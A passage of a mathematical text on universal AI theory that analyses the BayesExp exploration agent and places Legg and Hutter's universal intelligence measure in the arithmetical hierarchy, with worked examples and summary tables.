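BayesExp, the agent that switches between exploring and maximizing reward, explores when V_I is above a threshold ε_t. Leike and Hutter work out the details of a limit-computable version. Let H_t(ε) be the smallest k with Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε, which is the number of steps until at most a share ε of the remaining discount is left. Their agent does the following at step t:

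- If V_I for the next H_t(ε_t) steps is greater than ε_t, it follows an information-seeking policy that is within ε_t/2 of the best, for H_t(ε_t) steps.
- Otherwise, it follows a 2⁻ᵗ-optimal reward-seeking policy for one step.

The thresholds ε_t must be computable and nonincreasing, and both ε_t and H_t(ε_t)/(t·ε_t) must go to 0. For example, with γ_t = 2⁻ᵗ and ε_t = 1/√t, the threshold at step 10,000 is 0.01, so an exploration phase lasts 7 steps and the ratio is 7/100. If γ_t falls only like 1/t², no choice of thresholds works, because H_t(ε) grows in proportion to t.

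Leike and Hutter prove that, under these conditions, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. When the agent exploits, it has little left to learn, so the value of its reward-seeking policy converges to the best possible value. The share of steps it spends exploring goes to 0, so exploration does not affect the average in the limit.

We can make the agent limit computable by replacing the exact comparison between V_I and ε_t with the tolerant test described earlier. That test may start an exploration phase when V_I is only slightly above ε_t/2. An exploration policy within ε_t/2 of the best could then gain almost nothing, so the policy should be within ε_t/4 of the best instead. It is not known whether the original BayesExp is limit computable, but Leike and Hutter expect that it is not.

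### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = ∑_μ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) V_μ^π,

where μ runs over computable environments that never end, V_μ^π is the expected total reward of π in μ, and ℓ(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ's index in a list of environments. This is the length of the shortest program that prints the index, so simple environments count more. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complex environment.

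The definition needs a list of environments, and Legg and Hutter state that a machine can list the ones they allow. But no machine can list all estimable measures without also listing semimeasures that lose probability, as we saw for Solomonoff prediction. A machine can list all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, ν₀, ν₁, ν₂, …, which include environments that may end. Leike and Hutter (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015) sum over this whole list with discounting and the recursive value, so Υ(π) is the initial value of π in the universal mixture ξ.

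To see how much this choice matters, let γ_t = 2⁻ᵗ and suppose there are only three environments, each giving reward 1 at every step until it ends.

| Environment | Weight | Recursive value | Iterative value | Is it a measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never ends | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| ends after step 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise never | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | no |
| ends after step 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | no |

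The score is 13/16 with the recursive value and 5/8 with the iterative value. If we allow only measures, it is 1/2.

These papers do not place Υ in the arithmetical hierarchy. We derived the classification below ourselves, and it gives only upper bounds. Unless stated otherwise, π is a fixed computable policy, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ and its sum Γ₁ are computable.

### Summing over all environments

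Let wᵢ be the weight of νᵢ and Vᵢ the recursive value of π in νᵢ at the start. The weight wᵢ = 2^(−ℓ(i)) is lower semicomputable because a machine can find shorter and shorter programs for i. Vᵢ is also lower semicomputable because it is a sum of nonnegative lower semicomputable terms divided by the computable number Γ₁. In general the recursive value is only Δ2 because it involves division by ν(h), but here h is the empty history, which has probability 1.

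With approximations w_{i,k} and V_{i,k} from below, we get

Υ(π) > q ⇔ ∃n ∃k (w_{0,k}V_{0,k} + … + w_{n,k}V_{n,k} > q).

The two quantifiers merge, so Υ(π) is Σ1.

### Keeping only the measures

Now let T be the set of all i for which νᵢ is a measure. This holds if, for every sequence of actions, the probabilities of all percept sequences of the same length add up to 1. The sum is never greater than 1, so lower bounds are enough to express the condition:

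∀j ∀a₁…a_j ∀n ∃k (the k-th lower bound on ∑ νᵢ(a₁e₁…a_je_j) is above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

where the sum runs over e₁, …, e_j. So T is a Π2 set.

The restricted score is the sum of wᵢVᵢ over all i in T. Since the terms are nonnegative, it is the supremum of its finite partial sums, and it exceeds q exactly when

∃F (every i in F is in T, and ∑_{i∈F} wᵢVᵢ > q),

where F runs over finite sets of indices. The first condition is Π2 and the second is Σ1. With ∃F in front, the count gives Σ3.

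An oracle gives a better bound. A machine with oracle 0″ can decide whether i is in T with a single query. It can also estimate the total weight of all environments and find an N such that the weights after w_N add up to less than ε/2. Since no value exceeds 1, the environments after N contribute less than ε/2 to the score. The machine then estimates the sum of wᵢVᵢ over the members of T up to N with an error below ε/2. So it can estimate the score to any precision, which makes the score Δ3.

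The Σ3 formula uses only lower bounds on the score, while the oracle argument also bounds the score from above, through the total weight. This suggests a different count that starts with all environments and removes those that are not measures. In the example, the sum falls from 13/16 to 5/8 when we remove the second environment, and to 1/2 when we also remove the third. In general, the restricted score is the infimum of the sums we get by removing finitely many environments that are not measures. It is therefore at least q exactly when

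∀R (some i in R is in T, or ∑_{i∉R} wᵢVᵢ ≥ q),

where R runs over finite sets of indices. The first condition is Π2. The infinite sum is lower semicomputable, so the second is Π2 as well. The quantifier over R merges with the universal quantifier that follows it, and the restricted score is Π2. Since this score is a single real number, it makes no difference to the level whether we write "at least q" or "greater than q".

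A machine with oracle 0′ can approximate the restricted score from above. It estimates the sum over all environments and subtracts wᵢVᵢ whenever it detects that νᵢ loses probability.

### The original version

Legg and Hutter do not discount rewards, but they allow only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Every history with a larger total must therefore have probability 0. This condition is Π1, so the set of allowed environments is still Π2. Some of the environments we start with may give unlimited rewards, but we can stop counting once the total reaches 1. Stopping there does not affect the allowed environments, and it keeps all values lower semicomputable and at most 1, so the Π2 bound still holds.

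The classification could still depend on how the definition counts repeated environments. The list contains every environment infinitely often, and our sums count each index separately. If each environment counts only once, at its simplest index, the score is still Δ3, because a machine with oracle 0″ can also decide whether two indices belong to the same environment. But the Π2 argument does not carry over directly, because the sum can rise when the machine detects that two environments differ.

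Legg and Hutter attribute the uncomputability of Υ to Kolmogorov complexity, but in these bounds the second quantifier comes from selecting the measures. Replacing 2^(−ℓ(i)) with the computable weight 2^(−i−1) would leave both the Σ1 and Π2 bounds unchanged. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable". This is correct for the sum over all semimeasures, which a machine can approach from below, but a Π2 bound does not guarantee it for the original class.

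### Which decisions moved the level?

| Environments | Value | Policy | Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all semimeasures | recursive | fixed, computable | supremum | Σ1 |
| all semimeasures | iterative | fixed, computable | infimum | Π2 |
| all semimeasures | recursive | fixed, limit computable | oracle 0′ | Δ2 |
| all semimeasures | recursive | best possible | supremum | Σ1 |
| measures only | either | fixed, computable | supremum | Σ3 |
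| measures only | either | fixed, computable | oracle 0″ | Δ3 |
| measures only | either | fixed, computable | infimum | Π2 |

The last three rows describe the same number and differ only in the method of proof. The iterative and recursive values agree for measures, so the choice between them matters only if environments can end.

If the policy is limit computable, such as an ε-optimal version of AIXI, a machine with oracle 0′ can compute the policy's actions and estimate its score. If the input is the policy's program e, then e must halt on every history to define a policy. The set of pairs (e, q) for which e computes a policy with a score above q is then Π2, even when the score is the sum over all semimeasures. We can bring the level back to Σ1 by giving a program no further reward once it fails to halt.

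The highest possible score is Σ1 because a machine can search through ever longer plans and raise its estimate whenever it finds a better lower bound. AIXI attains this score if it uses the same universal machine as the score's definition. No computable policy attains it, but Leike and Hutter show that computable policies come arbitrarily close, since a program only has to store AIXI's actions for the first k steps, where k is large enough that later rewards hardly count.

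These bounds hold for every universal machine, but the scores can change drastically from one machine to another. Leike and Hutter describe an environment ν in which one initial action leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. In the universal mixture 0.999ν + 0.001ξ, every policy that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every policy that starts with the other action scores below 0.001.
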